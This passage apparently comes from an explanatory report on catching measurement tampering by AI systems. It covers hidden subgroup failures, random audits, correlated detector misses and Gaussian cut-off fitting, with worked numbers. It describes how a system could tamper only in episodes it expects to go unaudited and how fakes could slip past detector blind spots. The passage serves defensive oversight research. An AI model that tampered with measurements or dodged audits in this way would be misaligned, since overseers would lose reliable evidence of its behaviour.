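A high average can also hide a consistent failure. If a detector is right about all 950 ordinary examples in a held-out set but only 30 of the 50 that involve network access, its overall accuracy is still 98%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a 2025 paper, finds a similar problem in widely used benchmarks. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, but averaging hides coherent subsets where this pattern does not hold. Developers can report results for each type of example, but only for the types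 they thought to separate.

### Auditing a random sample

Random audits apply a resource-intensive check to cases from actual use, so they don't depend on guessing what tampering looks like. They can also find errors that two rules share. In the earlier example, Rule A accepts 8,125 programs, 500 of which are fakes. If the overseer audits 50 of the accepted programs at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 96%.

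That assumes the audit detects every fake. If it detects only one in five, the overseer's chance of finding at least one falls to about 46%. Any fakes that the audit passed could then contaminate the trusted set.

Audits can also miss rare tampering. If only 8 of the 8,125 programs were fakes, 50 perfect audits would miss them all about 95% of the time. That may be tolerable for faulty software that developers can fix later, but not where a single action could be catastrophic, and an audit after such an action would come too late.

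Audits also have to be unpredictable. A system that can tell which episodes people will inspect could behave well in those and tamper in the rest, and the audits would then provide little evidence about the unaudited episodes.

### Comparing detectors with different assumptions

Detectors that rely on different assumptions may make different mistakes. Roger and colleagues suggest combining the evidence-of-tampering probe with probing after concept erasure, which works best when fakes are common. They also suggest using several base models, both with and without fine-tuning the whole model.

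Suppose each of two detectors misses 20% of the vault's 2,000 fakes, and the overseer rejects anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, 80 fakes get through, but if they miss the same fakes, 400 do. The overseer can't tell these cases apart by counting how often the detectors agree, because they also agree when both are wrong. Probes that read the same measurement predictor are likely to share its blind spots, as Johnston and colleagues' anomaly detectors tended to fail together.

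Developers can deliberately look for disagreement that the known data doesn't reveal. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers that fit the known data but disagree with the existing labels on data that may have shifted. If such a classifier is easy to find, the known data does not determine how to label the new cases. A failed search is less informative, because such a classifier may exist but rarely be found by training.

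Roger and colleagues also propose comparing the predictions of increasingly strong models. Suppose successive models predict that an auditor will find profits of $2.1 million, $2.2 million and $2.3 million, and the next predicts $5 million. The jump might mean that this model is the first to account for a forged bank website in the plan. But a jump could also occur because a stronger model is the first to account for what would make an honest plan succeed, and there would be no jump if even the weakest model had accounted for the forgery.

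### Choosing a cut-off without labels

The overseer has no labelled fakes for setting a detector's cut-off, but may be able to set it using the scores themselves. If fakes mostly get low scores and real positives mostly get high ones, a chart of all the scores will have two humps. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves to the vault scores and treated the curve at lower scores as the fakes.

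They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. If the lower curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cut-off is

cut-off = μ + 1.645σ

because 5% of a Gaussian distribution lies above that point. The true labels showed that 3.8% of the fakes got through with the evidence-of-tampering probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. Both results were slightly stricter than the target, and the fit had used no labels.

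A low miss rate can still mean discarding many genuine successes. The evidence-of-tampering probe had an AUROC of 0.93 in this test, which is what two Gaussian curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2.1 would give. With those curves, a cut-off that lets through 5% of fakes would be 1.645, and about 32% of the real positives would fall below it. In the vault, the overseer would discard 1,900 of the 2,000 fakes, but also about 2,600 of the 8,000 genuine successes.

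The method assumes that there is one cluster of fakes and one of real positives. Roger and colleagues warn that real data may contain several of each. Suppose 90% of the fakes form the lower cluster, while the other 10% use a trick that the detector can't see and score as high as real positives. The fit would look just as good, but about 14.5% of the fakes would get through instead of 5%:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

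The lower cluster may also be something other than fakes. If tampering is very rare, the lower curve may fit an unusual group of honest examples, such as long programs. If the detector ranks fakes above real positives, as some detectors did on the stories, the lower cluster will be the real positives. Auditing a few examples from each cluster could expose these two mistakes, but it would probably miss a small group of fakes among the high scores.
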